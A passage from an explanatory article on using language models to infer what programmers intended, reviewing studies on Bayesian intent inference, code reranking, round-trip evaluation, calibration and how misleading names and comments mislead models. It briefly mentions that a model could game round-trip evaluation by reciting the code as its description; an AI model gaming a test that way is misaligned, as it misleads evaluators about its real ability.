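| Proposer | Whatever code and context are available | A list of intentions worth considering |
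| Error model | One candidate intention and the context | The probability that a programmer would write these three lines |
| Direct answer | The code, the context and a question | "This function returns the median of a list" |

To use a model as the prior, P(i | c) in the earlier formula, one has to hide the function's body from it. Otherwise the code counts twice, once in the prior and again when the error model scores it. A language model also assigns probabilities to strings of text, so the probability of a single intention is split among its possible phrasings, such as "return the median" and "find the middle value." A user can avoid part of this problem by listing the intentions as options A and B and reading off the probability of each letter, or by collecting many free answers and counting those that mean the same thing.

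The proposer only has to include the right intention in its list. It can rank the candidates poorly as long as something else selects the best one.

When used as an error model, P(x | i, c), the language model takes an intention as input and computes the probability of the existing code token by token. A model trained to write correct programs will give a low probability to a mistake that real programmers make often, because it computes its own probability of writing the code instead of the programmer's, which is the one the reader needs.

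Coding assistants mostly answer directly, which takes one request in plain English and often gives a good answer. The alternatives need probabilities that a tool's developer may not be able to get. Some commercial providers don't disclose them, as Domke notes in *Large Language Bayes* (2025). Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The same answer can follow any number of different reasoning passages, so its total probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute in practice.

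When an assistant answers directly, nobody can inspect the prior and the evidence separately. Suppose it says that the programmer wanted the upper median. It might have given great weight to the three lines of code, or it might have seen so many upper medians in similar programs that the lines hardly mattered. With separate numbers, a teacher who knows that beginners forget the even case 20% of the time could replace the 5% in the earlier table, and the textbook median would become the more probable intention. With only a direct answer, the teacher could ask the assistant to explain itself, but the explanation is also generated text and need not describe what produced the answer. Changing the function's name or body and asking again is more informative, and researchers have used that approach to study what names contribute.

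### Ellis's number concepts

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) presents a system that keeps these roles separate. One of its two tests was the Number Game, in which a player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges whether other numbers belong to it. The number 16 alone fits "square numbers", "powers of two", "numbers ending in 6" and many other concepts. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly certain that the concept is powers of two.

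The system worked as follows:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, read the example numbers and completed a sentence describing the hidden concept. Repeating this gave up to 100 proposals, from which Ellis removed duplicates.
2. A second, much smaller model gave each description a prior probability, without reference to the examples.
3. Codex translated each description into Python, and the system ran the Python on the numbers from 1 to 100 to find out which of them belonged to the concept.
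4. A formula scored how well the concept explained the examples.
5. The system multiplied the prior by the score, rescaled the results to add up to 1, and predicted whether a new number belonged by taking a weighted vote of the concepts.

The formula in the fourth step gives the probability of seeing a number X if the concept is C:

P(X | C) = (1 − ε) · [X ∈ C] / |C| + ε / 100

The bracket is 1 if X belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and |C| is the count of numbers from 1 to 100 that belong. The small number ε is a very simple error model that allows for an example chosen at random from the whole range. Without it, a single example outside the correct concept would rule that concept out.

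Dividing by |C| favours specific concepts. Seven of the numbers from 1 to 100 are powers of two, and fifty are even. All four examples fit both concepts, but if ε is negligible, each example is 50/7 times as probable under "powers of two". Over four examples the factor is about 2,600, which would overcome a strong prior in favour of even numbers. "Square numbers" scores poorly because 8 and 2 would have to be errors.

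With 50 to 100 proposals, the system closely matched the average ratings of eight people. The match was much worse when Ellis wrote the concepts in Python instead of English, or when the proposer guessed without seeing the examples. GPT-4's own yes-or-no probabilities differed markedly from people's ratings. Ellis points out that the Number Game has no correct answer about whether 60 belongs with 30, so this difference didn't make GPT-4 wrong.

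The second test did have correct answers. People saw coloured shapes and learned by trial and error which ones belonged to a concept, such as "the largest" or "green triangles". The data covered 112 concepts and 1,596 participants. This time GPT-4 made the proposals, 100 for each batch of shapes, and the full system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's responses. It was more accurate than GPT-4 answering alone, and within 3% of human accuracy. It sometimes made the same mistakes as people. When the right shape was the largest and also happened to be blue, both seemed to learn "largest blue".

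The extra machinery was worth having in 2023, since the same model did worse when it had to answer directly. But Ellis asked GPT-4 for only a yes or no, and a current model that reasons at length before answering might do much better.

On the shape concepts, an off-the-shelf language model's probabilities worked poorly as a prior because they depended too much on how a description was worded. Ellis had to replace them with a prior fitted to people's judgements, which scored each description using features of its meaning. Fitting such a prior for code would require a collection of functions whose programmers had said what they wanted.

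### Goals that nobody listed in advance

In their maze experiments, Tan and colleagues gave the program the possible goals in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied cases where the observer must first think of the possible goals. They gave a large language model a description of the context and used it to propose goals and estimate the probability of each. An explicit planner then evaluated the goals against the agent's actions. They report that the language model was "usefully informative" in both roles compared with a "structural baseline prior". Their one-page abstract gives no numerical results and does not describe the baseline, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was.

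A later experiment, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), shows more clearly why quick proposals need checking. In it, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. The word could be any of the 145 to 807 English words of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed. A simple n-gram model of English spelling, not a large language model, generated the proposals.

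In one example, the blocks spell "ink", and the proposer suggests "pink". The player then puts the T on top of the P. The planner gives this move a low probability under "pink", because someone spelling that word would be unlikely to cover the letter they needed next. The method therefore drops "pink", even though it is still a natural way to complete "ink". In scenarios designed to include such traps, both people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than the proposer alone. Across all scenarios, the combined method's guesses overlapped with people's slightly more than those of a method that considered every possible word (0.33 to 0.36, against 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

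A function called `median` invites the same quick completion, and its body, like the misplaced T, is evidence against the first guess.

### Large Language Bayes

Domke's method deals with a user who can describe a problem but doesn't know how to write a statistical model of it. A language model reads the description *t* and writes many candidate models, each a small program *m* in a statistical language called Stan. Every candidate then makes its own prediction from the user's data *x*. The method averages the predictions, giving each candidate a weight based on

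P(m | x, t) ∝ P(m | t) · P(x | m)

The language model supplies the first factor, a prior over programs. The second factor is the probability the candidate program assigns to the data.

Domke keeps duplicate programs in the sample and weights each copy only by how well it fits the data, so he doesn't need to know the value of the prior. If the language model writes one candidate nine times as often as another, the sample contains nine times as many copies of it, and multiplying by the prior as well would count the prior twice. Ellis instead removed duplicates and multiplied by an explicit prior. Domke's method is convenient when a provider won't disclose probabilities.

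In one problem, a user has recorded rain on 8 of the last 22 days, including the last three, and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. Domke had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, write 1,024 candidate programs, of which 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 0.36. Others accounted for the tendency of each day's weather to match the previous day's and predicted about 0.67. A plain average of all the candidates' predictions gave 0.57. The weighted average gave 0.79, because almost all the weight went to a single program that used the weather from several previous days.

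Domke saw no obvious benefit from weighting over the plain average on two of the five problems. On another, about a rod with a varying gold content, only about 1% of the candidates ran, but weighting them gave a clearly better result on the larger of two datasets.

Two papers from 2026 question the weights. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, which Domke co-wrote, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidates for each of three problems about losses from natural disasters. The original method gave one candidate a weight of 1.000 in two of the problems and 0.998 in the third. They then chose the weights by how well the candidates predicted data points left out of the calculation. This spread the weight over two or three candidates and predicted about as well, so the predictions did not require near-certainty about one candidate.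 Bhide and colleagues think the original method probably favored one candidate so heavily because none of the candidates was the true model. With enough data, a wrong candidate that is only slightly better than the others can take nearly all the probability.

Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, found that the weight also depends on how a candidate is written. In a standard example with eight schools, a program can draw each school's test effect directly from a bell curve with a certain centre and width, or draw from a standard bell curve and then stretch and shift the result. Both versions define the same statistical model, but Domke's method has to approximate P(x | m), and the approximation is better for one version than for the other. Their weights differed by a factor of 1.9 with eight schools and 8.9 with 64 schools. Across 360 programs from six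 language models, the share written in the first style ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

None of the three methods infers intent from ordinary software. Ellis's system infers concepts from examples, and the goal-inference work infers what someone wants from their actions. In Domke's method, the program is the hypothesis, but for someone reading `median` it is the evidence. One could adapt his method by asking a model for a thousand descriptions of what a function called `median` might be for, without showing it the body, and then weighting each description by how probable it makes the body's three lines. Judging by the 2026 criticisms, the result could be confident even when the true intention is not among the candidates, and it could change when someone rewords them.

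### Coder-Reviewer reranking

Probabilities running in both directions between descriptions and ordinary code do appear in research on writing programs. There the request is known, and the problem is to choose among many programs that a language model has written for it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, ranked the programs by

P(code | request) · P(request | code)

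The "Coder" factor is the probability that the model would write this program given the request. The "Reviewer" factor is the probability that the model would write the original request given the program, followed by an instruction to describe it. The same language model can compute both factors.

The Coder factor, P(code | request), is unreliable by itself. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so very short programs score well, including ones that do nothing but `return`. Dividing the log-probability by length overcorrects and favours long, repetitive programs. The Reviewer factor, P(request | code), penalises both kinds of program because the request is hard to infer from them. By Bayes' theorem, the product of the two factors ranks programs in the same order as P(code | request)² / P(code), provided the factors are consistent with each other. Code that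 would be common under any request therefore ranks lower.

The Reviewer gives a high score even to a program that consists only of a comment repeating the request, because the words match. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed comments and standardised function names before scoring.

Across eight models and six sets of programming tasks, the best version of the product beat the best version of the Coder score in 43 of the 48 combinations. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, with an OpenAI model from 2022, picking a program at random gave a correct one 49% of the time, compared with 45% for the plain Coder score and 57% for the product. Dividing by length narrowed the gap, with 60% for the Coder score and 62.5% for the product. Thus, even though the model had written the programs in response to the request, the request was a better guide to choosing among them when combined with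 a check in the other direction.

The same score can choose among descriptions of a fixed program. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) used a version of it to choose the best of 20 explanations before translating a program into another language. For inferring intent, however, equal weighting has an unwelcome side effect. When the code *x* is fixed and the intention *i* varies, Bayes' theorem turns the product into

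P(x | i) · P(i | x) ∝ P(i) · P(x | i)²

The product counts the fit between the intention and the code twice, but the prior only once. With the earlier figures for `median`, the textbook version scores 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.00225 and the upper median scores 0.10 × 0.80² = 0.064. When these scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the upper median gets 0.97 instead of the correct 0.64. If 20% of programmers forget the even case, Bayes' theorem gives the textbook median a probability of 0.69, but the product still ranks the upper median first.

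The score is thus biased towards intentions that make the code look deliberate, which makes it worse at finding bugs. *Explain-then-Translate* used an adjustable weight and divided by length, so its results would not match these numbers exactly. Using P(i | x) alone would remove the double counting, if the model could estimate it accurately.

### Round-trip correctness

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) presents a way to test coding models on real projects without paying people to write exercises. A model describes a stretch of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace the code with the description and have the model write the code again. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes the project's tests. They do this with three descriptions and average the results.

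The scores correlated closely with a standard measure of coding ability (0.96 on HumanEval). In a control, the description said only "TODO: Implement." Google's Gemini 1 Pro completed 34.8% of round trips with its own descriptions. Its score was 19.6 points lower in the control, so it got about 15% of the functions right from the name and surrounding code alone. Those successes reflect the model's prior rather than its descriptions.

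A successful round trip means that the description contained enough information to reproduce the code's behaviour. It doesn't mean that the description matches the programmer's intent, as `median` shows. Suppose the programmer wanted the textbook median and forgot the even case, and a model produces one of these descriptions:

- "Sort the values and return the element at index len(values) // 2." A model that follows this will write code that returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, exactly as the original does. The round trip succeeds.
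- "Return the median of a list of numbers." The new code will probably average the two middle values and return 2.5. Any comparison that includes an even-length list is likely to reject it.

Because the method compares the new code with the old, the first description, with the bug, passes, and the second fails even though it states what the programmer wanted. This comparison was reasonable for Allamanis and colleagues' purpose, since their real projects passed all their own tests. They warn that a model could cheat by reciting the code as its "description" and copying it back, but a description that accurately reports a bug gets the same perfect score without cheating, and it fits easily into 128 characters.

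If the code generated from a model's best short description of a function differs from the original, someone looking for bugs can use the generated code as a reference version and examine the inputs on which the two behave differently.

### Calibration

A probability for an intention is useful only if its source is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the guesses it rates at 70% are right, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated tool can still be inaccurate. For example, a tool that is right 64% of the time and always reports 64% is calibrated. If the same tool reported 97%, as the Coder-Reviewer product would for `median`, a programmer might accept its answers without checking and be wrong more than a third of the time.

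A common way to measure this is to sort the guesses into groups by reported confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of guesses in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of guesses in group b and N is the total. Zero is ideal, but a tool can score zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every guess, which does not help distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

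A language model's confidence can come from a number it states, the probabilities of its tokens, or how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question. These three measures may disagree. The third also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. At a low temperature, the most probable answer appears almost every time, so a 60% preference can look like near-certainty.

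The studies in this section suggest that raw scores need correction before anyone treats them as probabilities. Ellis fitted a temperature to his system's posterior. He also fitted a *Platt transform*, a simple curve that rescales scores to match observed results, to the system's predictions and another to GPT-4's answers. He fitted these corrections to people's ratings, so even the corrected numbers measure how well the system imitates human judgement, and they could still be wrong about a programmer. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest Coder score became *less* accurate as the number of candidates grew, because more of the candidates were bad programs with good scores. The weights of 1.000 in the disaster-loss problems implied more certainty than the data could easily justify.

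None of these studies measured whether a model's confidence about a programmer's intent matches how often it is right. The 2026 papers on Large Language Bayes come closest, but they concern statistical models, not the purposes of existing functions. Measuring this would require many functions whose programmers had said what they wanted, including a good number that don't do what was wanted. Checking confidence against test results is much easier, but a model could be perfectly calibrated about whether its code will satisfy a stated request and still be badly overconfident about what the programmer who wrote `median` wanted.

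## What names, comments and structure each contribute

In the earlier calculation for `median`, the function's name gave the textbook version its head start. To find out how much a model relies on such clues, researchers change the identifiers throughout a program, leave everything else alone, and repeat the question. The median function might then look like this:

```python
def method1(var1):
    var2 = sorted(var1)
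    return var2[len(var2) // 2]
```

The new version returns the same output as the old one for every list. `sorted` and `len` remain because they are Python built-ins, and renaming them would break the program. If a model's descriptions of the two versions consistently differ, the programmer's names must have influenced its description of the original.

### Summaries with and without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used four kinds of replacement name:

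| Scheme | Replacement names | What `median` might become |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Neutral labels that show only the kind of identifier | `method1` |
| Ambiguous | Strings of characters that look alike | `lIl1lI1` |
| Cross-domain | Words from an unrelated field, such as medicine | `adrenaline_fd` |
| Misleading | Words that suggest a different behaviour | `compute_max` |

The researchers took programs from two collections. ClassEval contains Python *classes*, which bundle data with the functions that work on it, called methods. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. Four models summarised the programs: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Qwen3-Coder 480B from Alibaba, DeepSeek V3, and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. GPT-4o then rated each summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether it captured the intent, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale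 of 0 to 100.

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper, with names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code and explained how a player wins. Without the names, it could still follow the code line by line, describing updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, but it never mentioned a game.

The scores show the same loss across the collection. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then the score after renaming:

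| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single method | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

On whole classes with their original names, the four models were within 1.5 points of each other. After renaming, they were up to 18 points apart, so the ordinary test had hidden a large difference in how much they depended on names. On competition code, the average fall was only 3.4 points. (The paper's text says less than three, and gives Llama's score after renaming as 80.2, but its own table has the figures above.)

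GPT-4o was both a subject and the judge, which is a weakness in the design. Favouritism towards its own summaries can't easily explain the main result, because GPT-4o's class score fell the furthest. More seriously, the judge compared each summary with a reference written for the original program. A summary would lose marks for describing the grid wrongly, but also for describing it accurately without mentioning Minesweeper. The score is therefore stronger evidence that the models lost the intent than that they misread the behaviour.

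### When structure reveals the purpose

One of the competition solutions compares each character of a string with its counterpart at the other end, then writes the smaller of the two in both places. The result always reads the same in both directions, so a reader can infer the code's purpose whatever its variables are called. Both before and after the variables were renamed, models described the code as turning a string into a palindrome.

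Even so, the summary that Le and colleagues quote omits part of the intent. It describes the code only as modifying characters symmetrically, but the function's original name was `makeSmallestPalindrome`. Someone relying on the summary wouldn't know that the programmer cared about choosing the smaller character.

Business and game logic often has no standard form to recognise. A function that multiplies one number by 0.9 when another exceeds 12 might give a discount to customers who joined more than a year ago, or it might slow a machine down when a reading gets too high. A reader can tell which only from names such as `price` and `months_as_customer`.

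The median length of a variable name was about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench. Renaming removed little information from LiveCodeBench's competition programs, because many of their variables already had names like `n`. Their scores probably stayed stable both because the algorithms were recognisable and because the original names were uninformative, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

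*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, using 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, could be determined from the nearby code. The test replaced each variable's name with either a neutral placeholder or a name that suggested the wrong type. Across three models, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points compared with the original names, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models could therefore disregard a name when the nearby code made the type clear, though inferring a variable's type is a much narrower task than inferring a function's purpose.

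The same researchers also kept the words but destroyed the structure, by shuffling all the tokens into random order. GPT-3.5 wrote one-sentence summaries, which the researchers scored by how much their wording overlapped with a human-written description. The score was 18.75 for ordinary code, 14.97 for code with placeholder names and 15.04 for shuffled code. On this measure, GPT-3.5 did about as well with shuffled code that kept its original names as with intact code that had placeholder names. However, overlap in wording mostly depends on getting the topic right, and a summary can do that and still be useless for finding a bug. Shen and colleagues saw nothing comparable on their other tasks.

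Function names seem to matter most. When the researchers replaced a single identifier, summaries scored 16.78 on average for a function name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. The function's name appeared only about once in each piece of code, so the number of appearances doesn't explain this order. A function's name is usually the programmer's shortest description of its purpose.

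Renaming experiments also tend to keep the names of functions defined elsewhere. In the renamed `median`, for example, the word `sorted` still reveals a lot. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving such functions neutral names where they are used and adding a block of code that links the new names to the old ones. Scores fell further than in a control with a similar block of useless code, for all four models and on both tasks. Some of what is attributed to structure in these experiments therefore comes from other programmers' names.

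### Names and the prediction of outputs

In a preliminary test by Le and colleagues, renaming reduced the share of program outputs that a model predicted correctly from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, although names should make no difference to this task. Le and colleagues don't say which model they used.

The main test used more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and the same four models as before. Averaging the published results over the models gives these percentages of correct predictions:

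| Collection | Original | Placeholder | Ambiguous | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

The look-alike strings did the most damage, and on competition code the misleading names did the least. Misleading names should have done the most if the meaning of the names were the whole problem. Strings such as `lIl1lI1` and `lI1lIl1` are hard to tell apart, so much of the loss they caused may come from mixing up variables. The smaller differences on ClassEval are also uncertain, given only 37 programs.

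Memorization may be another factor. Le and colleagues created new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the published collections, then counted how often a model gave the old output anyway. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with ambiguous names and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. Familiar names apparently helped these models recall memorized answers. The models rarely gave the old output on ClassEval, so memorization probably explains little of the loss there.

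The researchers released ClassEval-Obf, a version of the collection with the names in the code replaced, as a harder test of whether models can work out what code does. It is reasonable for that purpose because the correct output doesn't depend on any name. It would be a strange test of inferring intent, though, because it lacks the original names, which readers of ordinary software can use as evidence.

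*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 17 models tested on LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions generated by a language model. Replacing the names with placeholders reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where every function was already called `f`.

### Misleading names and comments

Replacing a name with a placeholder removes evidence, while using a misleading name supplies false evidence. To separate these effects, Shen and colleagues took names from one function and put them into another. They then showed a model the altered code with a description of each function and asked which description matched the code.

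GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with the original names. It scored exactly the same with placeholders, so the code's structure was enough for this task. With the donor's names, its accuracy fell to 76.11%, and the rest of the time it chose the description that matched the names instead of the one that matched the code. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 behaved similarly. The older GPT-3.5 fell to 52%, barely better than guessing.

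In one example, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computed the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholder names. The researchers then renamed the function `even_odd_count` and the variable holding the mean `even_count`. The first line still divided the sum of the numbers by how many there were, which makes no sense as a count of even numbers, but GPT-3.5 wrote code to count the even and odd numbers.

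Comments can mislead in the same way. Lam and colleagues inserted generic comments that contradicted the code, and accuracy at predicting outputs fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Putting similar messages in print statements lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, so the drop was not simply due to comments carrying special weight. Inserting a plausible but wrong hint about the program's result lowered it by 11.1 points.

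Asking models to work step by step reduced the loss from misleading comments from 24% of the original score to 15%, and the loss from false hints from 20% to 6%. Telling models to ignore the comments barely helped when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 45.7% to 45.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 64.5% when the code had no misleading comments. The instruction helped more when models worked step by step. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 70.2% to 82.1%, though it had scored 92.1% on the clean code.

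Models trained to reason at length did better with most of the alterations, but false hints affected some of them far more than others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high-effort setting, answered every question correctly before the hints were added and lost 28.4 points afterward. It lost 19.6 on its low-effort setting, so additional reasoning seems to have made it more likely to abandon a correct answer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B lost one point on average, but on 4 of the 479 problems it kept rechecking its work until it had written more than 32,000 tokens. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

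*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) is a case study of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to reconstruct readable code from two scrambled programs that contained wrong names. One program simulated physical forces and the other found routes. Wrong names survived in all 13 baseline runs. In 15 of 17 runs on the physics program, the model used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in the accompanying text. For example, it might call a force `attraction` next to a comment saying that the force repels.

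The model kept the wrong names in all nine runs in which it was asked to check them. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, it kept `attraction` in one of five runs and dropped the wrong names in the route-finding program in all five. In exploratory tests on code that was readable from the start, the model corrected misleading names each time.

The study is small, with two programs and a single author who judged the comments knowing which names were wrong. Still, the comments are hard to explain if the model had failed to understand the code. It may have treated the names as part of what it was asked to recover, which is a defensible reading of the request. But the reconstructed code then contains misleading names, and its next reader may not read the comments as carefully as the names.

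### How people compare with models

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer-science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student had 75 minutes for 12 questions and could use paper and pencil but couldn't run the code. The students were right 40.5% of the time on the original functions, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Rearranging the order in which the code appeared to run, without changing its results, reduced accuracy more, to 34.2%, and combining both kinds of change reduced it to 31.1%.

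The students gave about 120 answers for each version, so the losses from renaming amount to two or three answers and could easily be due to chance. Even the "original" functions had the neutral name `myFunct`, so the experiment shows little about the effect of losing a good function name. Students did take longer on the altered versions, averaging about a minute more than the 140 seconds they took on the original code.

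Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small open models. Five of them scored below 25% on every version, which is too low to tell us much. The results for the other two are more informative:

| Reader | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
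| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Both models handled uninformative names well but lost 11 or 12 points of accuracy when names were misleading, whereas the students lost two or three. This suggests the models were easier to mislead, although they had more accuracy to lose and the student figures are rough.

Students with more than a year's experience in a language did better with misleading names, scoring 55.6% compared with 40.5% on the original functions. None of the models showed a comparable rise. The researchers take the students' result as a sign that experienced programmers read the structure. They may be right, but 55.6% is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, which would be thin evidence for something as surprising as false names helping.

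The researchers also compared which questions were difficult for students and for models. The correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason, and 0.10 or less for the other three. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered at most 6% of the questions correctly, so the same questions can be relatively difficult for students and a model even when the model answers few of them correctly.

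On a separate set of 50 problems without human answers, replacing neutral names with misleading ones made the models more confident in their wrong answers on 24 problems and less confident on 26. A tool therefore couldn't rely on a drop in confidence to detect a misleading name. Neither of the two studies asked anyone what the functions were for, so they compare people and models on behaviour, and a comparison on intent has yet to be made.

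### Is it a fault to rely on names?

Renaming a function doesn't change its behaviour. The function `median` returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 whatever it is called, so a model that changes its prediction of the output after renaming has made a mistake. But a name is evidence of intent, because the programmer chose it to tell readers what the code is for.

The earlier `median` example shows how much a name should matter. With the name, a prior of nine to one for the textbook median led to a posterior of 0.36. Suppose a reader who sees only `method1` considers the textbook median and the upper median equally likely. With the same error model, the textbook median gets 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the upper median gets 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, so the posterior for the textbook median drops to 0.06.

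An ideal reader would therefore be much less suspicious of a bug after the renaming. The three lines look like a sensible way to pick the upper of two middle values, and the main hint that the programmer may have wanted something else is the word `median`. A model that gave the same probabilities for both versions would be ignoring useful evidence. Part of the drop in ClassEval summary scores also reflects this loss of evidence. A good programmer might guess "Minesweeper" from an unnamed grid, but no reader should be expected to recover the word with certainty.

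It is a mistake to keep trusting a name after the code has contradicted it. Suppose the same three lines appear under the name `maximum`. A reader might begin with a prior of 0.999 that the programmer wanted the largest value and 0.001 that someone copied an upper-median function and forgot to rename it. But the probability of seeing this code is perhaps one in a million in the first case and about 0.8 in the second. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives about 0.000001 and 0.0008, so the upper median is some 800 times as probable despite the name. By this standard, the models that chose the donor's description in Shen and colleagues' experiment were at fault, since they were given the correct description and could identify it when the names were neutral.

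Smaller contradictions are more difficult. If a comment on `median` describes averaging the two middle values but the code doesn't do this, they differ only for lists of even length. The comment may be out of date, or it may be the best evidence of a bug. *CodeCrash* counts a model as wrong if it follows such a comment when predicting the output, which is fair. But a model asked about intent should take the comment seriously, state what the code does, and point out the conflict. A model that relies on the name or comment to determine both what the code does and what the programmer intended can overlook a small change to the program's logic, as the next section describes. Names in respected software can also mislead unintentionally, as `LookupDict` in the Python library requests misled a coding agent.

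Training models to ignore names would be a poor remedy for misleading names. Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small model for code, on programs with placeholder names. Its summary score rose from 11.69 to 14.95 on code with misleading names but fell from 22.64 to 20.85 on ordinary code. Most names in ordinary software are at least roughly accurate, so the loss matters more than the gain except in settings such as malware analysis, where someone may have chosen the names to deceive.

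A tool can instead replace the names and ask a model what the code does, then restore them and ask what the programmer probably wanted. For `median`, the first answer should mention that the code returns the upper of the two middle values, and the second should mention the textbook median as a serious possibility. A programmer would want to see both answers, because a difference between them may indicate a bug.

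## Finding the intent of buggy code and missing the bug

To notice that a function departs from its purpose, a model has to recognise the purpose and also read the code accurately. These abilities can get in each other's way. Here is a faulty version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
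    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a, a % b)
```

The last line should read `return gcd(b, a % b)`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. Because one letter is wrong, the first argument never changes and the function always returns `a`. For 12 and 20, it returns 12 instead of 4.

A reader who skims past the wrong letter still knows what the programmer wanted. Skimming does little harm here, because hardly anyone would use repeated remainders just to return the first argument, while a slip in writing out Euclid's method is easy to make. People who read quickly also follow the meaning of a text while missing its misspelled words, which makes them poor proofreaders.

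In *Nuances are the Key*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) suspected that GPT-3.5 reads code in this way. They showed it this function and a second faulty version, which called itself with `a % b` and `a` in its last line, and asked for an input on which the two gave different results. GPT-3.5 replied that there was none, but for 12 and 20, one version returns 12 and the other returns 0. Li and colleagues' explanation, that this type of neural network tends to draw similar conclusions from inputs that differ by only a few tokens, is a conjecture, because they measured the model's answers and not what happened inside it.

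### Differential Prompting

Li and colleagues designed a method, Differential Prompting, that makes use of this weakness:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the function and describes what it is supposed to do.
2. GPT-3.5 writes two reference versions from that description.
3. GPT-3.5 proposes a varied set of inputs for the original function.
4. The tool runs both reference versions on one of the inputs. If their outputs differ, it discards the input. If they agree, it treats the shared output as the expected one.
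5. The tool runs the original function on the same input. If the result differs from the expected output, the tool reports a failing test. Otherwise it tries another input, up to a limit of ten by default.

For the faulty `gcd`, the description would mention the greatest common divisor. One reference version might use Euclid's method and the other try every possible divisor. Given 5 and 20, the original and both reference versions return 5, so the tool tries another input. Given 12 and 20, both reference versions return 4 but the original returns 12, so the tool reports a test with expected output 4.

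The tool runs the original function to determine what it does and uses the reference versions to determine what it should do, so the model never has to spot the wrong letter. Li and colleagues asked for varied inputs rather than inputs that would expose a difference, because GPT-3.5 had already failed to find such inputs in the `gcd` example.

### Results on QuixBugs

The main test used QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short Python programs that each contain one bug. The programs implement common algorithms such as merge sort and breadth-first search, and each comes with a corrected version. Li and colleagues removed the comments and ran the method ten times on every program. Two of the researchers scored the descriptions of intent by comparing them with each program's documented purpose.

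For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 directly whether a program had a bug and, if the answer was yes, asked for corrected versions or a failing test.

| Task | Differential Prompting | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intent of the faulty program | 91.0% | not tested |
| Write a version without the original bug | 74.6% | 6.8% |
| Find a correct failing test | 75.0% | 28.8% |

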